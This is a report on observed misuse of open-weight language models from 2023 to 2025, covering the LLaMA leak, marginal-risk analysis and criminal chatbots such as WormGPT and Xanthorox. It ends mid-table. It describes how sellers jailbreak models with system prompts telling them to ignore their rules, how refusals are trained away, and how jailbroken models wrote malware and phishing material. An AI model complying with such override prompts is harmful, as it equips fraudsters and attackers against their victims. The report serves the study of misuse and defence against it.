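# Observed misuse following major open-weight language model releases, 2023 to 2025

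## Open weights, marginal risk and how a misuse case is attributed

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, by predicting one word fragment at a time. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep them on their own machines and sell access. But between 2023 and 2025, Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and OpenAI all released capable models that anyone could download, and some people used such models for fraud, hacking and propaganda. People disagree about how much of that harm would have happened anyway. Opponents of open release stress that nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. Defenders answer that criminals also misuse ChatGPT, and that much of the information criminals can get from a model was already on the web.

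### What a developer gives up

Developers release an open-weight model as a downloadable file of weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and these are the part that matters for misuse. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Running one costs far less, and anyone with the file and a strong enough computer can do it. "Open-weight" is a more accurate term than the common "open source" because, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, many developers withhold the training data or the full code.

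A user of a closed model has no access to its weights. Each request goes to the provider's computers, which send back the answer. The provider can therefore refuse a request, log it, ban the account that sent it, and change or withdraw the model for all users at once, though providers do all of this imperfectly.

Once a user has the weights, there is no intermediary between the user and the model. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse, since a criminal can ignore them. A developer can train a model to decline harmful requests before publishing it, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo the refusals. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, published the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open-weight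 models.

A developer also cannot take a release back. Websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters casual misusers, but copies that people have already made remain. For example, Mistral AI's documentation page *Mixtral 8x7B* marks the model as retired since 30 March 2025 but still lists its weights.

### The releases

Open models predate 2023. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open, and says it released GPT-J in 2021. The model had six billion parameters, or weights, and performed about as well as a GPT-3 model of similar size, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021).

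Meta offered LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case, according to its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta dropped the vetting for Llama 2 and announced that the model was free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). Mistral AI tweeted a link to the Mixtral file with no explanation and published a description three days later, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Mixtral of experts*.

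| Date | Release | Developer | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | Open download |
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | Approved researchers, noncommercial use |
| 3 March 2023 | LLaMA leak | (link on 4chan) | None; outside Meta's approval process |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Research and commercial use |
| 8 December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | Apache 2.0, a permissive licence |
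| 2024 | Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 | Meta | Open download under Meta's licence |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Open download |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Open download |

The two releases of 2025 brought open models close to the best closed ones. DeepSeek-R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open-weight release since GPT-2 in 2019. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead. A criminal who runs a private copy of an open model instead of using a closed one therefore gives up much less quality than in 2023.

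### Four routes to the same model

Some people use open-weight models without downloading them. A misuser can reach such a model in four ways, which differ in who could notice the misuse and who could stop it.

1. He runs his own copy, at home or on a rented machine. The developer sees nothing. A cloud company that rents him the machine can close his account, but by default it has little idea what he is running.
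2. He pays a third-party host, such as Together or Amazon Bedrock, which runs the model and sells access. The host knows which model he is using and can ban him. The developer learns of it only if the host cooperates.
3. He uses the developer's own service, meaning its website, app or paid programming interface (API). Every control that a closed provider has applies here too.
4. He uses someone else's server, typically one whose owner installed a model and left the machine reachable from the internet. The owner could shut him out, if the owner ever looked.

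In a hypothetical case, police arrest a man who sent forty thousand emails posing as a bank. He wrote them with Heron, an open-weight model, by typing every request into the chat page on its developer's website. Newspapers report that criminals are exploiting open AI. But the company had his account and his prompts, and could have banned him on the first day. He could have used the website in the same way if the company had never published the weights. The case is therefore evidence about how well the company polices its website, and almost none about open weights.

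Now suppose the police find a copy of Heron on his laptop, altered so that it no longer refuses anything. In that case the release did supply the tool, and no ban could have stopped him. If he used Heron through a third-party host, the answer is mixed. The host could offer Heron only because the weights were public, but it could also have banned him.

Bans are weaker when a free copy of the model is easy to download. The release could therefore matter even in the website version of the case, because the man could have downloaded the file and carried on after a ban. But whether he would have done so is a guess, and his arrest is not evidence that he would.

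### Measuring what openness adds

Even the laptop version leaves something open. Perhaps he would have sent the same emails with a closed chatbot, or with a template from a forum. Marginal risk is the harm that an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible, and the standard method for assessing it comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They borrow from threat modelling in computer security and set out six steps, which go like this for the bank emails:

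1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, how it would work, and who would do it with what resources: a lone fraudster, say, sending fake bank emails in bulk.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Fraudsters sent such emails long before language models, so how many, and how many victims paid?
3. List the existing defences. Spam filters catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them, and fraud is already a crime.
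4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, which is whatever open models add on top of steps 2 and 3. The comparison can also be with a restricted release of the same model, in which case the analyst has to check how well the restrictions actually work and can't just assume that closed means safe.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the new risk, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

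Kapoor and colleagues then graded one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse: spear-phishing (scam messages tailored to their target), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. The studies on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biology, the four kinds of misuse for which a language model is the obvious tool, offered no evidence on step 4. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't by itself show that open models made things worse.

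Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two examples and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for the job, defenders can use the same models, and a closed provider would struggle to tell a malicious search for flaws from a legitimate one. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people, because open image models can learn a specific person's likeness, many of them run on a laptop or phone, and there were already victims.

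Measurements of marginal risk have remained inadequate since early 2024. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add over closed ones. Tse and colleagues likewise observe that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with what was already available.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is one of the better attempts to measure marginal risk. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it for biological and cyber misuse, as an attacker might, and compared the result with three open models (from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba) and with a version of the closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. The gpt-oss versions trained for misuse did not reach the "High" capability level, at which OpenAI considers severe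 harm significantly more likely.

The problem with these comparisons is the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, a world without modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already released. Almost any release looks harmless compared with last month's models, but small increases add up. If each of seven successive releases raised some risk by 10% over the one before, each increase could be considered minor, yet together they would nearly double the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. The problem also affects company policy. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how some developers now allow themselves weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with less protection.

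The sensible baseline for a single crime is whatever the offender could have used instead at the time. A pre-AI baseline is better for judging whether open models as a group have raised harm because it better reflects the total increase, though it can't separate their effect from that of closed models.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Much of the argument over open weights concerns harm far worse than fraud, so "catastrophic" needs a numerical threshold. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law enacted on 29 September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These figures are a drafting choice, and a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version gives the casualty threshold as more than 100 people.

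The law also attaches conditions that make it a poor fit for judging misuse. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, although the legislature noted that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A two-billion-dollar attack on a hospital network would fall outside the definition if a gang directed the model throughout. It makes more sense to keep the law's figures, drop these conditions, and define catastrophic misuse as a single deliberate incident, with any model, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage.

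SB 53 also contains a marginal-risk test, which uses a pre-AI baseline, at least for information. The law excludes harm from information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can cite a library book but not a competitor's chatbot.

### The detection gap

Counting cases is also difficult because closed providers can find misuse in their logs, while the developer of a downloaded model cannot. Tse and colleagues list "loss of visibility for developers" first among the misuse risks of open release. They write that after release, developers can't observe how people use the model, spot patterns of abuse or trace a given misuse to its source. This admission is somewhat more credible because Z.ai co-wrote it. They suggest partial substitutes, such as monitoring altered versions that people post publicly or inferring how people use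 private copies from abuse of similar closed services, but concede that none of these restores the lost visibility.

The detection gap is the difference between the chances that someone notices misuse of a closed model and misuse of a private copy of an open-weight model. Suppose a thousand fraudsters use a closed chatbot and another thousand run their own copies of an open-weight model. If the provider catches 200 from its logs and the police happen to find 10 of the others, the gap is 19 percentage points, and published cases will show twenty times as many fraudsters using the closed model even though the misuse was equal. Any comparison of case totals needs a correction for this gap. The gap depends more on how people access the model than on the model itself, so misuse of an open-weight model on its developer's own website is about as likely to be noticed as misuse of a closed one.

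Individual cases are still useful, but each one raises three questions. The first is which model was used. A seller's claim is weak evidence, and a name like "DeepSeek" can mean either the downloadable weights or the developer's website. The second is whether the offender used their own copy, a third-party host, the developer's service or someone else's server. The third is whether anyone confirmed actual harm, such as victims, lost money or damaged systems, rather than just an attempt, an advertisement or a researcher's demonstration.

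## The LLaMA leak of March 2023 and the predictions that followed

Meta shared LLaMA's weights only with applicants it had vetted, but about a week later, on 3 March 2023, someone posted the files as a torrent on 4chan, a largely anonymous forum. Torrent users download pieces of the files from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, the engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched. Meta would not say whether the files were genuine, but it acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

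Meta filed takedown requests against copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA*, but Fortune (2023) reported that the company did not give up on open research. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher who had helped build Anthropic's security team, later said in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (Filan, 2024) that Meta probably expected the leak, since someone among thousands of recipients was likely to share the files.

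### What leaked, and what it took to run

LLaMA came in four sizes, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) names only the smallest and largest as part of the first torrent, but CyberScoop listed all four as available within days. The 13-billion-parameter version mattered most. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters and ran on a single data-centre graphics card.

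At first, most people lacked the hardware to run LLaMA. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own a machine that could run the largest version. Even the smallest version used about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory for one early downloader, whose post appears in gHacks' *Brace for impact*.

This barrier fell within a week, at least for the smaller versions. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. This shrank the 7-billion version to 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion version to just under 8. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, describes running the smaller one on his laptop that night and the larger one the next morning. Within three more days other hobbyists were running the 7-billion version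 on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. The Pi took 10 seconds per word fragment and the phone took 26, which was too slow to be useful.

A spammer would still have found the raw model awkward to use, because it continued whatever text he gave it and had not been trained to follow instructions. On 13 March, researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that did follow instructions. They spent $500 on having an OpenAI model write 52,000 example exchanges and less than $100 on training, according to Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. Stanford held back the trained weights but published the code, and before the end of March a Stanford graduate had posted his own version. The people who warned about the leak were right about access, since by April a criminal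 with some technical skill could run a private chatbot for next to nothing, without any company being able to see what he typed.

### The warnings

Ladish made the best-known forecast on Twitter just after the news broke: "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." He called open-sourcing such models "a terrible idea". The reasoning behind the tweet is that a scam message tailored to its target works better than a generic one, but somebody has to research the target and write it. A language model could do the writing, and perhaps the research, for thousands of targets at once.

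Willison, who was delighted to have the model on his laptop, also listed what could go wrong: spam, automated romance scams, trolling and hate speech, disinformation, and automated radicalisation, which worried him a lot. CyberScoop reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote more generally that each widely distributed model was another chance for someone to find "a genuinely dangerous feature" in it.

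On 6 June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and warned of LLaMA's potential for misuse in "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment, and other wrongdoing and harms" (full text in Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They wrote that LLaMA produced a note in which a stranger poses as someone's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused to write one. They acknowledged that criminals had already misused ChatGPT for malware, phishing and financial fraud, but argued that a company can respond by updating a model it hosts centrally and can't do the same for a leaked one.

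They also asked Meta what it had done to track LLaMA's use in fraud and spam campaigns on its own platforms. Meta was well placed to answer because it runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and can look for such campaigns where victims receive them.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a wave of misuse

*The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published in AI as Normal Technology within days of the leak by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputed the predictions of widespread misuse. They began by noting that people had predicted a wave of malicious use before. Models "only slightly less capable" than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been public for years, but Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no documented malicious use apart from one research study.

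Narayanan and Kapoor thought it unlikely that the misuse was happening unreported, because plenty of other bad behaviour had come to light. Students cheated on homework, bot-written submissions overwhelmed a science fiction magazine, and the news site CNET published investment advice full of errors. Narayanan and Kapoor classed all this as non-malicious, since the people responsible wanted to save time or make money, not to harm the recipient. The distinction matters for open models because non-malicious misusers can use closed models just as well. OpenAI can train ChatGPT to refuse to write disinformation, but it can't stop students from asking for essays.

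They then offered a reason for the silence. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they argued that the cost of writing lies is not what limits a disinformation campaign. Spam might be similar, because the spammer's difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related point to the New York Times that May, in a report that the NZ Herald reprinted: nobody can stop people from producing toxic material, but social networks can stop it from spreading. (LeCun was defending his employer's strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the companies selling closed models had an interest too, in exaggerating the danger of open ones.)

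Narayanan and Kapoor based their claim about spam on a paper by Cormac Herley, who argued that Nigerian scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. They later added a correction after Jenna Burrell, who had spent years doing fieldwork, told them that Herley's paper rested on thought experiments that did not match how people in Nigeria use the internet. Scammers there have to mention Nigeria because they can't easily move money from abroad, and their stories became more plausible over time, whereas Herley's theory implies the opposite. Narayanan and Kapoor called this a compelling reason not to rely on Herley's arguments about scams.

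After the software engineer Grady Booch pointed them to criminals who were experimenting with ChatGPT to write malware, they made another update. They conceded that it would count against open release if malware made with language models turned up in real attacks, or if open models enabled more of this misuse than ChatGPT already did. They also said that criminals were not short of technical expertise anyway.

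Finally, they proposed that people rethink the risk if reports of malicious misuse stayed "conspicuously absent in the next few months". A lower risk would be an argument for open release, though they took no position on whether developers should release their models. They preferred helping people defend themselves over trying to restrict the supply of spam, and they wanted companies that host models to publish audits of misuse.

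The lack of apparent misuse after GPT-J's release is weak evidence about LLaMA. GPT-J had been out for less than two years, and it matched a GPT-3 model of its own size, whereas the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the much larger full GPT-3. The bottleneck argument holds up well for disinformation, where distribution is hard. It is less convincing for fraud that depends on long conversations, such as romance scams, because the scammer's time is a major constraint. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves thought personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models, for both fraud and disinformation.

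### What people did with LLaMA in 2023

The first misuse observed was hate speech. Siegel (2023), in *‘RedPilled AI’*, found 4chan users sharing altered LLaMA models within two weeks of the leak, along with guides to setting them up. Their screenshots show chatbots asserting that Jews control the flow of information and seek world domination. Users also built characters to mock groups they disliked, including a black woman called "Trinity" and a left-wing activist called "Antifa Patty". Other bots wrote scenes of extreme violence. Siegel documents hateful use of private copies but presents no evidence that anyone was radicalised or attacked as a result. The posters made some of these characters with Character.AI, a closed service, which suggests that LLaMA was not essential.

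Misuse did not always depend on the leak. The software engineer Alfredo Ortega put the 13-billion-parameter model on the chat platform Discord as a bot nicknamed BasedGPT, and users got it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

The episode people cited most was Stanford's public demonstration of Alpaca. Stanford took the model offline on 21 March, about a week after putting it online, citing "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters", according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The NZ Herald reprint adds that Moussa Doumbouya, a Stanford researcher, had got the model to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being caught and to write in support of Hitler's views. In a private chat, he compared distributing it to leaving "a grenade available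 to everyone in a grocery store". Tatsunori Hashimoto, who led the project, said the team had become increasingly concerned about misuse. But Doumbouya produced the text while checking what the model would do, and nobody reported a victim.

Sexual role-play was probably much more common. *Incident 578* in the AI Incident Database records allegations that people used LLaMA for chatbots that act out rape and abuse in text, and Fortune (2024) reported that by January 2024 many sex chatbots ran on its successor, Llama 2. Most of this falls outside misuse, because a private conversation with a program, however unpleasant, is not by itself an attempt to harm someone else. The senators' Tinder example is closer to misuse. They wrote that people had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app. Other users may well have been deceived, but the letter gives no names,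 numbers or losses.

Some criminals tried models derived from LLaMA. *Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024) studied 212 malicious services and projects from February to September 2023, when sellers launched WormGPT and other criminal chatbots. Two of the projects used Pygmalion-13B, a role-play model based on LLaMA. But such services most often abused OpenAI's models, usually with prompts that bypassed the models' refusals. Lin and colleagues found in tests that some of the tools could write working malware and phishing emails. They did not trace any of this output to a victim.

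### How the forecasts did in the first year

The table scores each forecast on what people had publicly documented by March 2024.

| Forecast | Result after one year |
|---|---|
| Ladish: loads of personalised spam and phishing | Unconfirmed; no known campaign used LLaMA |
| Senators: spam and fraud | Unconfirmed; the Tinder bots are the nearest case |
| Senators: malware | Criminal projects used a LLaMA descendant, but no known attack did |
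| Senators: privacy violations | Too vague to score |
| Senators: harassment | Hateful chatbots, but no identified target |
| Willison: trolling and hate speech | Correct within two weeks |
| Willison: automated radicalisation | Unconfirmed; bots existed, but no known recruits |
| Clark: discovery of a dangerous feature | Too vague to score |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: possible continued silence | Held for spam, fraud and disinformation; failed for hate speech |

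Ladish's forecast was the clearest of the warnings, but even he gave no quantity or deadline. In April 2024, thirteen months after the tweet, he still spoke of mass automated phishing as something he expected people to do, and described a system that would research the targets, write the emails and send them. He hadn't changed his mind about the danger, but he didn't claim that phishing on this scale had begun.

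The senators warned of the "potential" for misuse, which no outcome could refute. Their term "privacy violations" could mean anything from stalking to a model repeating a phone number from its training data. Clark's dice metaphor sets no deadline, so a year with little misuse can't count against his prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor were more accurate on spam and fraud, with some qualifications. Siegel did report malicious use within three months. Neither of their conditions on malware was clearly met for LLaMA, because there was no known attack and Lin and colleagues found that criminals relied mainly on OpenAI's models. In a February 2024 review, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, found the evidence on scams and disinformation incomplete, which is a weaker conclusion than low risk.

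How much the lack of published cases should have lowered estimates of misuse depends on how likely heavy misuse was to become public. Suppose someone in March 2023 thought there was a 50% chance that criminals would use LLaMA heavily for spam and fraud within a year. If such use had an 80% chance of producing a published case, a year without one should lower the estimate to about 17%. If it had only a 20% chance of producing one, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

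Matt Salganik, a colleague of Narayanan and Kapoor, raised this problem at the time. He noted that wildlife biologists give extra weight to sightings of species that are hard to spot, and that malicious users might be harder to spot than cheating students. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was possible but implausible, because software that detects machine-written text works fairly well on large collections even when it misjudges single messages. But someone has to collect the messages first, and the software can at best show that a machine wrote them, not that LLaMA did. For misuse of private copies, the 20% figure is probably closer to the truth than the 80% figure.

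## Criminal chatbots from WormGPT to Xanthorox, 2023 to 2025

In June 2023, three months after the LLaMA leak, a seller who called himself "Last" began offering a chatbot named WormGPT on Hack Forums, an English-language forum with a busy market in cybercrime tools. He advertised it as an alternative to ChatGPT that would do "all sorts of illegal stuff". WormGPT was the first well-known criminal chatbot, meaning a chat service sold to criminals as unrestricted, and many sellers have since copied the idea or just the name. If these products run on open-weight models, open releases are supplying criminals directly, but if they are ChatGPT or Gemini under another name, they are mainly evidence of how well closed providers keep criminals out.

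### WormGPT and its imitators

WormGPT did not depend on the leak. Its maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told the reporter Brian Krebs that it had used GPT-J, EleutherAI's 2021 model, since launch (Krebs on Security, 2023). He reportedly began work in February 2023, before the leak, according to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a report for the security company Cato Networks. Nobody outside the project confirmed which model WormGPT used.

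If WormGPT was built on GPT-J, as its maker claimed, it weakens the argument that Narayanan and Kapoor had drawn that March from how little misuse of GPT-J had been reported, because three months later someone was selling the model to criminals. The delay probably had more to do with ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and created the demand, than with anything about GPT-J. So a year or two of little reported misuse after a model's release does not prove that nobody will build a criminal product on it.

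A WormGPT subscription cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost around €5,000. Kelley (2023) warned about the bot in July in *WormGPT*, a post for the email security company SlashNext. He had it write an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice and called the result "remarkably persuasive", a phrase that The Record's *By criminals, for criminals* used in its headline. Readers who saw the email on Krebs's site were less impressed, and one commented that it had "pretty much all the red flags". Kelley's post ends by offering a demonstration of SlashNext's product, which blocks such emails.

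WormGPT's maker told Krebs that roughly 200 people had paid for it. He said he had started blocking some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime. He also said WormGPT was no different from other uncensored models or a jailbroken ChatGPT, meaning one prompted to ignore its developer's rules. Krebs published the interview on 8 August 2023, and WormGPT's developers shut the chatbot down the same day, blaming the publicity.

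Payments continued for another month. Lin and colleagues found 84 payments, totaling $28,325, to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September. The researchers also paid for WormGPT but never received access, and other buyers reported the same on forums. Some people who did get access were disappointed. ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* quotes a review that calls WormGPT "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT".

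FraudGPT went on sale in July 2023 at €90 a month, and its seller promised phishing emails, malicious code and hacking tutorials. DarkBERT, DarkBARD and BLACKHATGPT appeared in August. Lin and colleagues paid for FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and received nothing, while DarkBERT's seller became suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them. Forum users accused the sellers of FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD of running scams, and the only known financial losses from this trade are those of some customers. Nobody has established what model any of the four ran on, or whether all of them existed as working products.

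### What the 212 services in the Malla study were

Lin and colleagues counted 212 malicious applications built on language models, which they called "Malla", but only 14 were products on the criminal market. To find these, they collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums using 145 search terms, filtered them with GPT-4 and checked what remained by hand, which left 25 listings for the 14 services.

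The other 198 were free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people build chatbots on top of existing models and share them. Lin and colleagues found 749 candidates by keyword, used a text classifier to pick out 571 with suspicious descriptions, and kept those that produced usable malicious code, phishing emails or phishing pages when asked. The ones on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary chatbots. These usage figures don't measure crime, because a person might want a jailbroken chatbot for sexual role-play or swearing.

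The 212 services used eight underlying models. Six were closed: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 from OpenAI, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The two open models were Pygmalion-13B, which descends from LLaMA, and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a version of Llama 2 that does not refuse requests. Only two of the 198 free chatbots ran on an open model, while 174 ran on GPT-3.5.

Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 paid services. Six of the nine used OpenAI models, two (CodeGPT and MakerGPT) relied on jailbreak prompts, and one, FreedomGPT, used the altered Llama 2. For some services, the model's name appeared in the source code, the network traffic or the page where the seller hosted the bot. For three, Lin and colleagues also trained a classifier on about 15,000 responses from six candidate models and used it to identify the most likely one. Its precision and recall were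 0.87 in testing, and its results agreed with the other evidence.

Lin and colleagues call Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 "uncensored", along with the two open models, because they did not refuse harmful requests. The term can mislead because the Davinci models were available only through OpenAI's API. When OpenAI retired both on 4 January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working.

Enforcement was weaker where closed models were still available. Lin and colleagues reported the free chatbots to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. By March 2024, 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT and 87 of the 125 on Poe were still online. Poe also hosted a demonstration copy of the paid service XXXGPT throughout the eight months Lin and colleagues watched it.

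### How well the products worked

Quality varied widely and had little to do with price. When Lin and colleagues asked the nine services for malicious code, the share of answers that compiled ranged from 5% for XXXGPT to 67% for EscapeGPT. Evil-GPT, which cost $10, did better than BadGPT, which cost $120 a month. EscapeGPT's phishing pages always displayed properly in a browser, but only a third of the next best service's did. FreedomGPT, the one service with an open model, produced compilable code 21% of the time and no working phishing pages.

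Two security professionals reviewed 30 code samples that had compiled and evaded VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus products, and judged 26 of them malicious. In a harder test, the services wrote 50 programs to attack specific known flaws in VICIdial, a call-centre program. Of these, 22 compiled and none worked. Seven programs did succeed against WebGoat, a practice system that its makers deliberately left vulnerable.

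The chatbots' phishing material was also easier to recognise than what criminals already had. Lin and colleagues showed emails and web pages to 83 people recruited online. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5. For web pages, the figures were 73% and 58%. One reason was that the chatbots relied heavily on urgent demands for account details, which people have learned to distrust. The study tested models from 2023 and left out sender addresses and links, which often give real phishing emails away. But it is one of the few direct comparisons with pre-AI tools, and by that measure the products of 2023 added little.

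Lin and colleagues then checked whether the services' output had appeared in real attacks. They compared it with past VirusTotal reports, 71 phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages and found no match. This is weak evidence that the output wasn't being used, because a language model writes something slightly different each time, which makes an exact code match unlikely, and 71 emails is a tiny sample.

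### Tracing the later products

By 2024, "WormGPT" had become a brand name that sellers used for different chatbots. A seller with the handle xzin0vich advertised a new WormGPT on BreachForums, another criminal forum, in October 2024, and a seller called keanu advertised a different one in February 2025. Both sold access through the messaging app Telegram, where xzin0vich's channel had about 7,500 members. Simonovich did not have access to the sellers' servers or code, so he had to work out which models the bots used from their replies.

 

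Simonovich used jailbreak prompts to get each bot to reveal its system prompt, the instructions that a seller adds before every conversation. keanu's bot identified its model as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Simonovich concluded that the seller was using xAI's API with instructions for Grok to ignore its rules. The system prompt of xzin0vich's bot included an instruction that WormGPT should not answer as "the standard Mixtral model". The bot also gave technical details that match Mixtral's design, and Simonovich concluded with high confidence that it ran on Mixtral.

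The instruction that names Mixtral is good evidence, since a seller has little reason to plant it. The rest of the evidence is weaker, because models sometimes misstate what they are and can't inspect their own structure. The model may just have repeated published figures. Neither xAI nor Mistral AI answered The Record's questions about the findings (*Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*). Simonovich told The Record that xAI could in theory spot such system prompts and cut off the seller's access, though he expected a cat-and-mouse game. Mistral can't do either to someone who runs their own copy of Mixtral, but nobody established whether xzin0vich did that or paid a hosting service.

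Nytheon AI is a much clearer case of criminals using open-weight models. Simonovich (2025), in *Uncovering Nytheon AI*, describes a site on the anonymous Tor network that offered six models for different tasks, such as coding, translation and reading images. He retrieved the list of models from the site and examined its code and network traffic. The operators ran versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Reka Flash 3 on their own server. Five of the six models shared a long system prompt with instructions to comply with illegal requests.

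Xanthorox looked like the same sort of product. Its developer announced it privately in October 2024 and advertised it openly from February 2025, at $300 a month or $2,500 a year for an advanced package. He claimed it used custom models on his own servers and did not depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. He also said it was for security research and threatened to ban anyone who used it to make phishing sites.

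Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested Xanthorox for the security company Trend Micro and reported the results in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. The chatbot wrote clear, effective code for hiding malicious programs, but it could not go online and had no information about fairly recent security flaws. They were puzzled that much of its system prompt was a jailbreak. Someone who controls their own model doesn't need one, because they can download a version with the refusals already removed. When they asked what model it was, its replies repeatedly named Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's computers.

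Google confirmed to Sancho and colleagues that Xanthorox had been accessing Google's models in breach of the company's rules. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Xanthorox combined several commercial AI products, including Gemini, with free open-source software, and that Google disabled the accounts it found. Customers who paid for a private, self-hosted AI were therefore sending at least some of their requests to Google. Xanthorox is the only product in this trade whose underlying model has been publicly confirmed by the model's provider.

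Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested two more products that appeared in the second half of 2025. KawaiiGPT is free on GitHub, and its creator reported more than 500 registered users. WormGPT 4 cost $50 a month or $220 for life, and its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. Both produced simple attack scripts and ransom notes on request. WormGPT 4's developers keep its model secret. KawaiiGPT's creator says he built a custom model, but Unit 42 could not confirm this.

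### Whose models the sellers used

The table gives the seller's access route. Buyers of the paid services had to go through the seller, who could read their requests.

| Product | Date | Underlying model | Open or closed | Access route | Price | Confirmed victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | June 2023 | GPT-J, according to its maker | Open | Probably own copy | €60 to €100 a month | None known |
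| FraudGPT | July 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | €90 a month | None known |
| XXXGPT | July 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Closed | Third-party host (Poe) | $90 a month | None known |
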